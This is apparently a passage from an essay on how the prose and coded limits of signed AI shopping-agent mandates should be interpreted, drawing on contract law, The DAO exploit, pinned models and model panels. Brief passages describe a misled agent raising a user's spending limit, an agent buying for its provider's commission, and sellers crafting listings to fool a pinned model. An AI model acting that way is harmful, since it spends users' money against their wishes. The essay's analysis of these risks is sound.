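The comment on mistaken orders, also in the South Carolina Senate's *Journal of the Senate*, treats a wrong amount as a separate kind of error. The sender normally bears that loss. But the sender doesn't have to pay the excess if the sender and the bank had agreed on a procedure for catching errors, the sender followed it, and the bank would have caught the error by following it too.

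Neither set of rules directly covers the shoe mandate, since it isn't a cheque and other law governs consumer card payments, but the reasons behind both sets are still useful. Cheques developed for clerks who could read both versions of the amount, while machines process bank transfers using the number. A merchant's payment code is in the same position as the bank's machine, which supports letting it rely on the field. By the same reasoning, Ana should get a warning that the field will prevail over the sentence she approved.

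Software can also use the duplication to catch errors. Adams advises against stating an amount twice, partly because a reader who looks at the eye-catching figures can miss an error in the words. A program, which doesn't have that weakness, could extract "200 dollars" from the text, compare it with a field of 200000, and withhold the signature request until they match. This works only if the text contains a price, and the agent instructions that Chiao reproduces keep guidance on price out of the mandate.

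### Recitals and improper purposes

Many contracts and deeds begin with recitals, which explain the background and aims, followed by operative terms, which create the rights and duties. In *Ex parte Dawes* (1886), Lord Esher of the English Court of Appeal said that clear operative terms prevail, even over a clear recital that contradicts them, but that clear recitals govern the interpretation of ambiguous operative terms. The usual justification is that the parties make their commitments in the operative terms and use the recitals only to explain why.

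The purpose text in the shoe mandate is an operative term, because nothing else in the mandate identifies what Ana wants. Without it, the agent would have authority to buy anything refundable, or perhaps nothing at all. Treating the text as a recital and only the hard limits as operative works for the 210-dollar shoes, where the limit is clear and prevails over the wish. It works less well for the garden hose, where the limit and the text don't contradict each other. A maximum of 200 dollars restricts what the agent may spend and doesn't instruct it to buy anything that costs less. In an AP2 0.2 mandate, the product list identifies the goods, so any description beside it would be closer to a recital.

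Company law also restricts how directors may use powers that are broad on paper. In *Howard Smith v Ampol* (1974), Ampol and an associated company held 55% of the shares in R. W. Miller, an Australian company. The directors preferred a rival bidder, Howard Smith, and issued it enough new shares to reduce that 55% to a minority. The company's rules let the directors issue shares, the company did need money, and the directors weren't seeking personal gain. The Privy Council still agreed that the share issue should be set aside, because its main purpose was to change who controlled the company.

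The UK Supreme Court applied the same principle in *Eclairs v JKX* (2015). The rules of JKX, an oil and gas company, allowed its board to suspend the voting rights of shareholders who didn't properly answer questions about who had an interest in their shares. Shortly before an annual meeting, the board used this power against two investors it regarded as corporate raiders. The court held that the power existed to obtain information, or to deal with the consequences of not having it, and that the board could not use the power to influence the outcome of votes.

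These cases support Ana against the provider of her agent. If the agent buys the hose, the provider can't defend itself just by showing that the purchase stayed under 200 dollars. But the principle depends on why someone used a power, so it doesn't cover an honest misreading of "cool". If the agent chose loafers to earn its provider a commission, the purpose would be improper even if the loafers were acceptable. It is hard to establish why a language model did something, so a court would probably look at the provider's conduct, such as a system prompt that favours products with a commission.

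An outsider who deals with a company in good faith, without knowing of the improper purpose, can still usually rely on what the directors did. *Hambro v Burnand* (1904) applies a similar idea to agents. An underwriter with written authority to issue insurance policies for a group of members at Lloyd's of London used it to issue policies guaranteeing the debts of a company in which he had an interest. The Court of Appeal held the members liable to the lender, because the policies were within the written authority and the lender had acted in good faith.

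For the loafers, this gives the same result as the letter-of-credit cases. An innocent merchant keeps the money, and Ana claims from the provider. The merchant has no such protection for the hose, because it received the words "red shoes" and can hardly claim that it didn't know the purpose.

### Code above description

The best-known attempt to put code above prose was The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain and raised about $150 million worth of ether in May 2016. Under its terms, the website's explanations of how the fund worked were "merely offered for educational purposes", and the code controlled if the two differed.

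The code included a function that let an investor leave and take their share into a new fund. The function moved the investor's ether, then sent a reward payment, and only then set the investor's balance to zero. On 17 June 2016, an attacker used a program that responded to the reward payment by calling the function again. The balance was unchanged, so the function moved the same share a second time. The attacker repeated this until about 3.6 million ether, roughly a third of the fund, had been moved out.

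An open letter published in the attacker's name argued that the withdrawals were legitimate because they followed the code. Nobody has established who wrote it, but the argument is a fair application of The DAO's terms. Most of the Ethereum community rejected the outcome anyway. On 20 July 2016, they changed the blockchain's software so that investors could recover their ether. A minority thought the original result should stand and continued the unchanged blockchain as Ethereum Classic.

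A rule putting code first may still work. The minority accepted its consequences, and no court decided whether the attacker had breached The DAO's terms. But the episode shows that people may adopt such a rule without expecting it to apply to a result like this one. The investors had agreed to be bound by code whose behaviour few of them understood. A signer who accepts that limits alone decide is in a similar position if the agent has set the maximum at 2,000 dollars and the signer hasn't noticed. Card customers can ask their bank to reverse a payment instead of having to rewrite a blockchain, and the card network then has to decide whether the words count.

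In its 2021 advice to the UK government on smart legal contracts, the Law Commission of England and Wales calls a contract with some terms in ordinary language and some in code a hybrid contract. It concluded that existing law could deal with such contracts, and encouraged the parties to state which part prevails if the two conflict. Without such a statement, a court would have to interpret the contract as a whole.

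For terms written in code, the Law Commission proposed a **reasonable coder** test. A court would ask what the code would mean to a reasonable person who understands code, which can differ from what the code does when it runs. If code meant whatever it did, a program could never fail to carry out the contract, and every bug would be part of the agreement.

A reasonable coder who knows AP2's units would read a field of 200000 as 2,000 dollars, but would probably suspect a mistake if they also saw the words "no more than 200 dollars". The reasonable coder test can therefore reveal a conflict that the merchant's software can't detect, but it doesn't by itself determine which amount should govern. The test is less helpful with The DAO, because an expert reading the code carefully might have noticed that someone could repeat the withdrawal, and might also have concluded that nobody had intended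 it.

### The argument over putting limits first

The main argument for letting limits decide is that every verifier can check a number. The merchant, the wallet provider and a court will all agree that 210 is more than 200, and they can check this in milliseconds without trusting anyone's model. The experiment by Shimizu and colleagues supports this argument, since models that disagreed widely about what a shopper had permitted almost never exceeded the shopper's stated maximum. A merchant that can rely on the limits also knows its risk before shipping. If a sale could later fail because a judge disagreed about what "cool" meant, merchants might refuse agents' orders or charge more for them.

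Putting limits first can work against the signer when the agent chose the number and the signer wrote the words. In the camera demonstration by Aviv and colleagues, the user asked to spend no more than $50, and the misled agent set the maximum at $80. If that mandate had also contained the user's original sentence, a rule that put limits first would have given the attacker's figure precedence over the user's own, and checking that figure accurately would have done little for the user.

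This objection is weaker when the agent wrote both parts, as it did in the shoe mandate. An agent that sets an inflated limit can write an equally permissive sentence. The text protects Ana only if it preserves something she typed herself or is more likely to notice on the approval screen. The signature covers both parts but doesn't record who wrote each, so a later reader can't tell which deserves more trust unless the mandate includes that information.

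Letting the text narrow the limits keeps most of the advantages of both approaches. Code still enforces a maximum that no interpreter can raise, and the user's 50 dollars overrides the agent's 80. The signer doesn't have to prove which part is wrong, because the lower amount applies either way. This seems the best default for the agent and its provider, who have the conversation with the signer and can judge what the words rule out.

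The narrowing rule has drawbacks too. A mistaken refusal can be as bad for the user as a mistaken purchase if the concert sells out while the agent waits for clarification. The rule also needs someone to apply it. A compromised agent will ignore the text, and if the merchant's code doesn't read it either, the purchase will go through as if only the limits applied. The rule then affects only who bears the loss.

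It would be reasonable to let the limits decide doubtful questions of taste, but still expect merchants to refuse when the product is plainly something else. In the terms used above, a merchant would treat only the most obvious cases as belonging to *N*. It would ship the tomato-red loafers and the white trainers, but refuse to ship the hose. This is easier for the merchant than judging what is cool, though software or staff would still have to read the words.

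### What a limit covers

The argument for putting limits first relies on the assumption that limits don't need interpretation. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and his American critic Lon Fuller debated a similar assumption in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1958. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a penumbra, where it is debatable whether the word applies and someone has to choose.

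A 200-dollar limit also has borderline cases. The shoe mandate's limit includes tax and delivery, but that doesn't settle whether a 190-dollar pair from abroad is within the limit if the courier collects 25 dollars in customs duty at Ana's door. The merchant's code correctly finds that 190 is below 200, but it has no figure for the duty.

Fuller thought that a rule's purpose matters even where its words seem clear. He asked whether Hart's rule would forbid local people from mounting a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. In another example, a rule forbids sleeping in a railway station. One man has dozed off sitting upright while waiting for a delayed train. Another has settled on a bench with a pillow and blanket but hasn't yet fallen asleep. The rule applies only to the first man if taken literally, although its purpose is presumably to keep people from using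 the station as a bedroom.

Similar cases arise with Ana's 200-dollar maximum. A shop might charge 240 dollars for two sizes of the same shoe and refund 120 when she returns the pair that doesn't fit. The charge exceeds the maximum, but she ends up spending 120. Another agent might place two orders of 150 dollars, each under the maximum, and spend 300 in total. A program that compares each charge with 200 dollars will refuse the two-size order, which Ana would probably accept. It will allow the two 150-dollar orders, which she wouldn't accept, unless another check limits the agent to a single order.

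Hart could reply that such cases are rare, and that people need to be able to rely on a rule's ordinary meaning without first debating its purpose. That is a good reason to let software refuse the 240-dollar charge. A merchant that made exceptions whenever a larger charge seemed consistent with the signer's aims would no longer be enforcing a limit. But Fuller's examples weaken the claim that putting limits first removes the need for interpretation. A programmer had to decide whether the limit applies to each charge, to the total over time or to what the signer finally pays, and may never have discussed that choice with the signer.

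The purpose text can help clarify an ambiguous limit, much as a clear recital helps clarify an ambiguous operative term. If Ana's text included "I only have 200 dollars until payday", customs duty and a temporary charge of 240 dollars would both count towards the limit. The nine words she signed don't show whether either counts.

Even a yes-or-no limit can be ambiguous. The shoe mandate requires the purchase to be refundable, and a program can check whether the merchant has answered yes. A merchant that offers only store credit, or keeps 40 dollars as a restocking fee, might answer yes in good faith. The purchase would then pass every verifier's check, and Ana would learn that she couldn't get her full 120 dollars back as money only when she asked for a refund.

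## Ways to settle the reading in advance

Ana could have avoided the surprise over her refund by settling what "refundable" meant before she signed. She could settle what "cool" means in six ways. She could add a list of acceptable products to the mandate, decisions about some hard cases, or a record of what she told her agent. Or she could choose who will interpret her words later, either a particular model, a panel of models, or a person, including herself.

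### Signing the reading

The most direct method is to sign a reading instead of the sentence, as AP2 0.2 does with its product lists. Any merchant's code can check such a list, and Ana only has to spend a few minutes looking at the products. The main weakness is that the list leaves out shoes that go on sale after she signs.

A rule can cover shoes that aren't on sale yet. On the colour wheel that web designers use, hue runs from 0 to 360 degrees, with pure red at 0. The standard web colour "crimson" has a hue of 348 and "tomato" a hue of 9. A rule that accepts hues from 340 to 355 allows crimson and excludes tomato, which is what Ana wants if she meant a bluish shade.

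If Ana dislikes dark shoes, her rule needs a limit on brightness as well as hue, because a typical burgundy has a hue of 345 and differs from crimson mainly in being darker. The rule also depends on the merchant's data. Lighting changes the colours in a photograph, a striped shoe has several hues, and a merchant who knows the rule can enter a hue that passes. A rule for "cool" in the sense of stylish is even harder to find. An agent could substitute "among the shop's ten best sellers", which code would enforce exactly, but Ana may not like those shoes.

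### Signing decided examples

Ana could instead keep her nine words and sign some decisions beside them. Here is a short set for the shoe mandate:

| Shoes | Do they fit the request? |
|---|---|
| Burgundy leather loafers | Yes |
| The same loafers in pink | No |
| The same loafers in tomato red | No |
| Crimson trainers with a cartoon cat on the side | Yes |
| White trainers with crimson soles | No |
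| Crimson trainers half a size too small, listed as "runs large" | No |

Ana's decisions about the tomato-red loafers and the cartoon cat suggest that "cool" describes the shade, since she rejects a smart pair in a warm red and accepts a silly pair in a bluish red. Her other decisions narrow down what "red" and "my size" mean. The pairs she accepts belong to the last section's *P*, and the pairs she rejects belong to its *N*.

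A magenta pair is still undecided, because magenta is somewhere between crimson, which she accepts, and pink, which she doesn't. She could add magenta to the table, but then a shade between magenta and crimson would be in doubt.

Kripke's problem also applies to examples, because any short list of them fits more than one rule. If the burgundy shoes were leather and the pink ones canvas, an interpreter might conclude that Ana wants leather. Using the same loafers in three colours makes this misreading less likely, because only the colour changes.

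A merchant's code can apply an example only to that exact product, so a model or a person still has to judge other shoes. The examples can also be used to test the model that interprets Ana's instruction. Before she signs, her agent's provider can run the model on all six pairs. If the model accepts the pink loafers, the provider knows that the interpretation is wrong. The provider can repeat the test when it replaces the model and go back to Ana if an answer changes. A model that passes may still classify magenta differently than Ana would.

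This method takes more of Ana's attention than approving one sentence does. It works badly if the agent chooses easy examples, such as whether blue shoes count as red. Six such questions would use up her patience without clarifying what her instruction means.

### Signing the context

If Ana has already told her agent that bluish colours suit her, the mandate can include that remark, along with her size, the date and whatever else the agent knew when it drafted the text. Everyone who receives the mandate can then interpret her words using the same background.

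Including the conversation in the mandate can expose a lot of private information. A merchant who needs only a shoe size might also learn about a wedding, a foot problem, or Ana's willingness to pay 20% more for the right pair. The mandate can instead contain a hash of the conversation, and Ana or the provider would then need to produce the conversation only in a dispute.

A plain hash doesn't hide short facts well. A merchant who received the hash of "European size 39" could hash every shoe size in the same format and see which one matched. AP2's format prevents this by adding a random string to each hidden item before hashing it. In one of its examples, the last four digits of a payment card have their own random string, because a computer could otherwise try all 10,000 possibilities almost instantly.

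Ana's agent could hash each message separately in this way, so that she could reveal her remark about bluish colours without revealing the rest. This would make selective quotation easier, because she could also withhold a later message saying that any red would do. But the mandate would show how many messages were hashed, so whoever decided the dispute could ask to see the missing ones.

Somebody also has to keep the conversation, because nobody can recover it from the hash if the provider deletes it after a month. The reasonable-reader test is unlikely to bind the merchant to remarks it saw only as a hash. Hashed context is therefore most useful between Ana and the provider, which can't then deny what she told its agent.

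Signing the context also adds more text to interpret. In a long conversation, Ana may have praised a tomato-red pair on Monday and said on Tuesday that warm colours make her look ill. A record of both remarks doesn't show which one she was relying on when she signed.

### Pinning the interpreter

A **pinned interpreter** is a named model version with fixed settings, which the mandate designates to decide what the text means. It works like a dated reference in a contract. If Ana and the merchant can both run the pinned model on the loafers and get the same answer, they have little left to argue about. Getting the same answer requires fixing more than the model's name:

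| What to fix | Why it matters | Can the customer of a hosted model fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the learned numbers that make up the model | A new version can read the same words differently | Only by choosing a version name, while the provider offers it |
| System prompt and the exact question | A change of wording can change the verdict | Yes |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature | They control how random the answer is | Less and less |
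| Inference software and hardware | Rounding differences can change an answer | No, the provider chooses them |
| The mandate, its context and the product listing | A new title can make a product look more suitable | Yes, by saving and hashing them |

The mandate also needs a rule for turning the model's output into a decision. If the model answers "probably", for example, the merchant has to know whether to ship.

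**Sampling settings** are becoming harder to fix in advance. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company removed temperature and two related settings from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, so a request that includes them now returns an error. Google deprecated the same three settings in July 2026. A mandate that specifies "temperature zero" may therefore rely on a setting that the model's provider no longer accepts.

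The bigger problem is that providers retire their models. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for public models. Suppose Ana signed a mandate on 15 September 2026 that named Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic announced that model's retirement on 30 September. Her agent bought the loafers on 10 October, but she didn't open the box until December. Requests to the model began failing on 30 November, so by then nobody outside Anthropic could use it to check whether tomato red was cool.

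OpenAI promises a longer general minimum of six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or legal compliance requires less. It announced on 11 June 2026 that the August 2025 version of GPT-5 would shut down on 11 December. GPT-4.1 got only three months, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. Some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but few people would do that for a purchase as small as a 120-dollar pair of loafers.

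OpenAI also scheduled its stored prompts for shutdown on 30 November 2026. A mandate that only referred to OpenAI's copy of its system prompt would have lost part of its interpreter even if the model had remained available. The prompt's full text belongs in the mandate, or in a file whose hash the mandate contains.

Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and deprecated it eight weeks later. Since then, it has routed requests for 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A merchant who requests the model named in the mandate now gets an answer from its successor, without an error. With Anthropic, the request fails, which is inconvenient, but the merchant at least learns that the pinned model is gone. A program can guard against silent replacement only if the response identifies the model that produced it and the program checks that it is the right one.

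One side in a dispute can also have access to a model that the other side lacks. In September 2026, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had actively used them before. Google Cloud blocks new access to a model one month before retiring it. An independent expert who had never used the model might be unable to check an answer that existing customers could still reproduce.

Even while a hosted model is available, outsiders can't see which weights produced an answer. This matters if Ana's claim is against the company that runs the model, because the company would be conducting the test that decides its own liability. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how third parties can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without full access to them. The approaches included repeating the computation,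 running it inside protected hardware, and using zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the private data behind it. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Verifiability Trilemma" as the current bottleneck for running language models on decentralised networks, so an affordable solution for purchases such as shoes is unlikely soon.

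Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models and hopes to make past models publicly available again. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* attributes retirements to the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available. Preserved weights might let Anthropic answer a court's question years later, but they don't give Ana or the merchant a way to check the answer.

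A model with public weights avoids most of these problems. The mandate can contain a hash of the weights and a list of the software, and anyone with suitable hardware can keep a copy. Two people using the same kind of hardware should get identical answers if their software removes rounding differences between runs. But they have to store a large file and maintain old software, and they may have to accept a model less capable than the best hosted ones.

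Pinning also preserves the model's mistakes. If the pinned model misreads "runs large" as a reason for Ana to buy a larger size, it will keep making that mistake for as long as the mandate lasts, even after a newer version gets it right. The model is also a fixed target for dishonest sellers. A seller who has a copy can privately test thousands of product titles until one causes the model to classify an orange shoe as a cool red. The mandate can remove some of this risk by letting either side reject a pinned reading that no sensible person could accept, although they may then disagree about what is sensible.

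Pinning is more practical for a purchase within the next two weeks than for a dispute next year, when the model may no longer exist. To make pinning useful for longer, the provider can save the listing, the question and the model's answer when the agent buys the loafers, and sign all three. This record can show whether the agent bought these loafers in line with the designated reading, but not what the model would have said about a different pair.

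### Using a panel of models

If one model might misread "cool", several models could vote. The mandate would name the panel, the question and the share of votes needed. The mathematics behind this idea goes back to a theorem about juries that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that Condorcet considered majority votes between two options. If every voter is more likely to be right than wrong and they make their errors independently, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

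Suppose five interpreters each have a 90% chance of correctly deciding whether the loafers fit. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1²

= 0.59049 + 0.32805 + 0.07290

= 0.99144

The terms give the chances that five, four and three interpreters are right. Their sum is about 99.1%, so the panel is wrong in about one case in 117, compared with one in ten for a single interpreter.

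**GenLayer's design.** GenLayer is a blockchain project that uses such votes to settle questions ordinary code can't answer. Its validators, the computers that check transactions, each run an AI model. GenLayer describes the process as follows:

1. One validator, the leader, answers the question and proposes a result.
2. The other validators work on the question themselves and submit encrypted votes.
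3. The leader reveals its data, and the validators reveal their votes.
4. If a majority agrees, the network accepts the result. If not, it may choose a new leader or mark the case "Undetermined".
5. Anyone can appeal for a limited time. After that, the result is final.

Whoever writes the program also decides what counts as agreement. They can require the validators to produce identical output, which suits a yes-or-no question about the loafers. For longer answers, they can have a model compare the outputs against criteria written in advance. GenLayer's *Optimistic Democracy* calls this the Equivalence Principle, because validators can agree without using the same words.

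An appellant must put down a deposit, which may be lost if the appeal fails, and receives a reward if it succeeds. According to GenLayer's *Appeals Process*, new validators join the original ones and first decide whether the case needs reconsidering. If it does, a new leader answers the question again and the whole group reviews the answer. The number of validators doubles with each further appeal.

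GenLayer's *Announcing Testnet Bradbury*, from January 2026, gives the panel's starting size as five, with room to grow to 1,000. It also estimates that a lazy validator who always agrees with the leader gains nothing if validators earn 60 to 100 times the cost of running their models. A question that costs one cent to answer would then need a fee of 60 cents to a dollar, which is small compared with the price of the loafers but large compared with the price of a box of tissues. GenLayer planned to test the estimate on a trial network, along with the effect of models making the same mistakes.

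GenLayer's system rewards validators who vote with the majority and penalises those who don't, so an operator is paid to predict the other votes, which is a different task from working out what Ana meant. Encrypting the votes prevents validators from copying each other. *The Challenges of Semantic Consensus* (jmlago, 2025), an essay defending GenLayer's approach, argues that strangers who can't communicate have only the evidence to coordinate on. If they see a photograph of a black dog, the safest vote is "black".

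This works for the colour of a dog, but "cool" has two common meanings. If most people think of style first, a validator who sees signs that Ana meant the shade still has a financial reason to vote for style. The essay acknowledges that the process converges on the validators' majority view, which may not match any outside truth. Ana can agree in advance to accept that view, as people accept an arbitrator's decision, but then the 99.1% figure no longer describes her chance of getting the shoes she wanted.

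**Shared errors.** The calculation also assumed that the five interpreters make independent mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this assumption on nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, a task quite similar to deciding whether a product fits a description. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer.

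The models tended to be wrong about the same sentences. In the main test, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always fail together. Kohli converts this into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*),

where *k* is the number of models and *r* the average correlation. With five models, this is 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.39), or slightly less than two. All nine provided about 2.2, and even an unlimited number of similar models would provide only about 2.6.

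To see the effect on Ana's panel, suppose that in 39% of cases the five interpreters all give the same answer, right 90% of the time, and that in the other 61% they err independently. The correlation between any two is then 0.39, and the majority is right with probability

0.39 × 0.9 + 0.61 × 0.99144 ≈ 0.956.

The panel now makes a mistake in about one case in 23. The result also depends on how the errors cluster. In a beta-binomial model, where some questions are harder than others for all five interpreters, the panel is right only about 92.6% of the time with the same correlation.

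Kohli's actual panel of nine models gained even less from voting. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. On the other two sets, the best model beat the panel. All nine models agreed on 319 questions in the main set and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent voters with the same average accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Giving more weight to the better models recovered little of the lost accuracy.

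People disagree on many of the questions, so the models were probably less accurate overall than they would be for most shoes. But only doubtful cases need a panel. Newer and better models may not help much, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

jmlago argues that even validators running the same model vote independently if each starts from a different random seed, the number that determines its random choices. This is true only of the random part of their answers. Imagine a model that always answers nine out of ten questions correctly and always gets the tenth wrong. Five copies with different seeds are right 90% of the time, exactly like one copy. jmlago treats this as a separate problem of bias, and suggests giving validators different roles, such as a sceptical lawyer or an auditor. Kohli found much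 the same correlation with three versions of the prompt, but that doesn't directly test a panel with mixed roles.

A large panel can also make an uncertain reading look certain. The last model we imagined for Ana's shoes accepted the tomato-red pair in 55 of 100 attempts. A majority of five copies with different seeds would accept it about 59% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 copies about 99.9%. The larger vote would almost always give the same result, even though single attempts split almost evenly on whether the pair was "cool". The vote count would be more informative than the verdict, so a mandate could require four out of five copies to agree and send closer cases to Ana.

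### Returning doubtful cases

Ana knows what she meant, or at least can decide now. AP2 can bring her back into the transaction through the `unresolved_constraint` error, which a verifier returns when it doesn't recognise a constraint and can also return when it can't confirm that the purchase satisfies one. If the mandate fails to authorise the purchase, the error is `invalid_mandate` and the refusal is final.

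These outcomes fit the three groups of purchases in the last section well. A merchant could accept the crimson trainers, refuse the garden hose as invalid, and return the magenta pair as unresolved. In AP2 0.2, however, ordinary code checks every constraint, so the error will mostly occur when a merchant's software doesn't recognize a type of constraint. That code doesn't process the word "cool", so it can't flag it as doubtful. To use the error for doubtful wording, the parties would have to define a text constraint and agree on who applies it.

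In AP2's *Flow Examples*, the merchant or the company that holds Ana's payment details then returns the error and brings her back. Her trusted surface shows the exact purchase, and her approval replaces the one the agent would have given. Her signature covers this pair in this shop at this price, so nobody has to interpret "cool" for the purchase.

But Ana delegated the errand so that she wouldn't have to be there. If she is asleep when the message arrives, the shoes may sell out before she answers. A simple rule can help the agent decide when asking is worthwhile. Let *q* be the chance that the purchase is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, and *c* the cost of asking, including the risk from delay. The agent should ask if

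*q* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose returning unwanted loafers would cost Ana 15 dollars in postage and trouble, and she would pay a dollar to avoid an interruption. The agent should ask her when the chance of a mistake is more than 1 in 15, or about 7%. For concert tickets that cost 1,000 dollars and can't be returned, even a small doubt could justify a question, unless she would probably lose the seats while the agent waited for an answer.

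*q* is hard to estimate. A model that confidently interprets "cool" as stylish won't detect a need for clarification. And Shimizu and colleagues found that even when models detect missing product information, they sometimes buy anyway.

Merchants may also prefer not to ask the user for approval. AP2 allows them to ask but doesn't require it, and an agent that gets an error can try another shop. A careful merchant could therefore lose the sale to one that checks only the price. The mandate can reduce this problem by listing the doubts that must be referred to Ana and stating what happens if she doesn't reply within, say, six hours. For shoes, the sensible default is not to buy.

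People who approve ten requests a week may stop reading them. A question about one specific doubt, such as "These are magenta. Do they count as red?", is easier to answer carefully than a general request to confirm. The agent can then add Ana's answer to the signed examples, so it doesn't have to ask about magenta again. Many questions are also easier for her to answer before she signs, when she is already looking at the screen.

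**A named adjudicator.** If Ana doesn't want to be asked, or the dispute arises after the purchase, the mandate can name someone else to decide. Heurist's *internetcourt* (2026) describes a service in which the parties agree in advance on a statement to judge, guidelines for judging it, and what counts as evidence. For the loafers, the statement could be "these shoes fit the description", and the evidence could include the listing and Ana's messages. If both sides later agree on the result, the case ends at once. Otherwise, an AI jury on GenLayer decides for one party or returns "UNDETERMINED".

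EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes* (October 2026) reports that Jeremy Allaire, who runs the digital-currency company Circle, described a plan to combine AI jurors or arbitrators with human ones. They would review disputed work by AI agents and decide whether to release the payment. Allaire did not describe the system as live.

An adjudicator gives the parties a final answer without a court, but the fee may exceed the value of the shoes. The adjudicator can also go out of business or decline to rule, so the mandate needs to state who bears the loss if there is no ruling. Otherwise, an "undetermined" result leaves the money with whoever already has it, usually the merchant once the purchase is complete.

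### What each method settles

The shoe mandate left four things unclear: which of two meanings "cool" had, where the boundary of "red" lay, what size "my size" referred to, and details Ana never mentioned, such as the number of pairs. The table shows how far each method resolves them. "Decided" means that the parties get an answer, though it may not be the one Ana would have given.

| Method | Ambiguity | Vagueness | Dependence on context | Silence |
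|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign the reading | Removed | Removed for listed products; a rule can also cover new ones | Removed if the list specifies sizes | Removed for quantity and any other detail with a field |
| Sign decided examples | Removed if the examples separate the meanings | Reduced | Removed only for facts the examples state | Removed only for details the examples cover |
| Sign the context | Often removed | Mostly remains | Removed for facts known at signing | Reduced if Ana mentioned the detail earlier |
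| Pin the interpreter | Decided by one model | Decided by one model | Remains unless the mandate also fixes the facts | Decided by one model |
| Use a panel | Decided by majority | Decided by majority | Remains unless the panel sees the facts | Decided by majority |
| Return doubtful cases | Removed if Ana answers; otherwise decided by the adjudicator | Removed for this purchase if Ana answers; otherwise decided by the adjudicator | Removed if someone notices that a fact is missing | Removed if someone thinks to ask |
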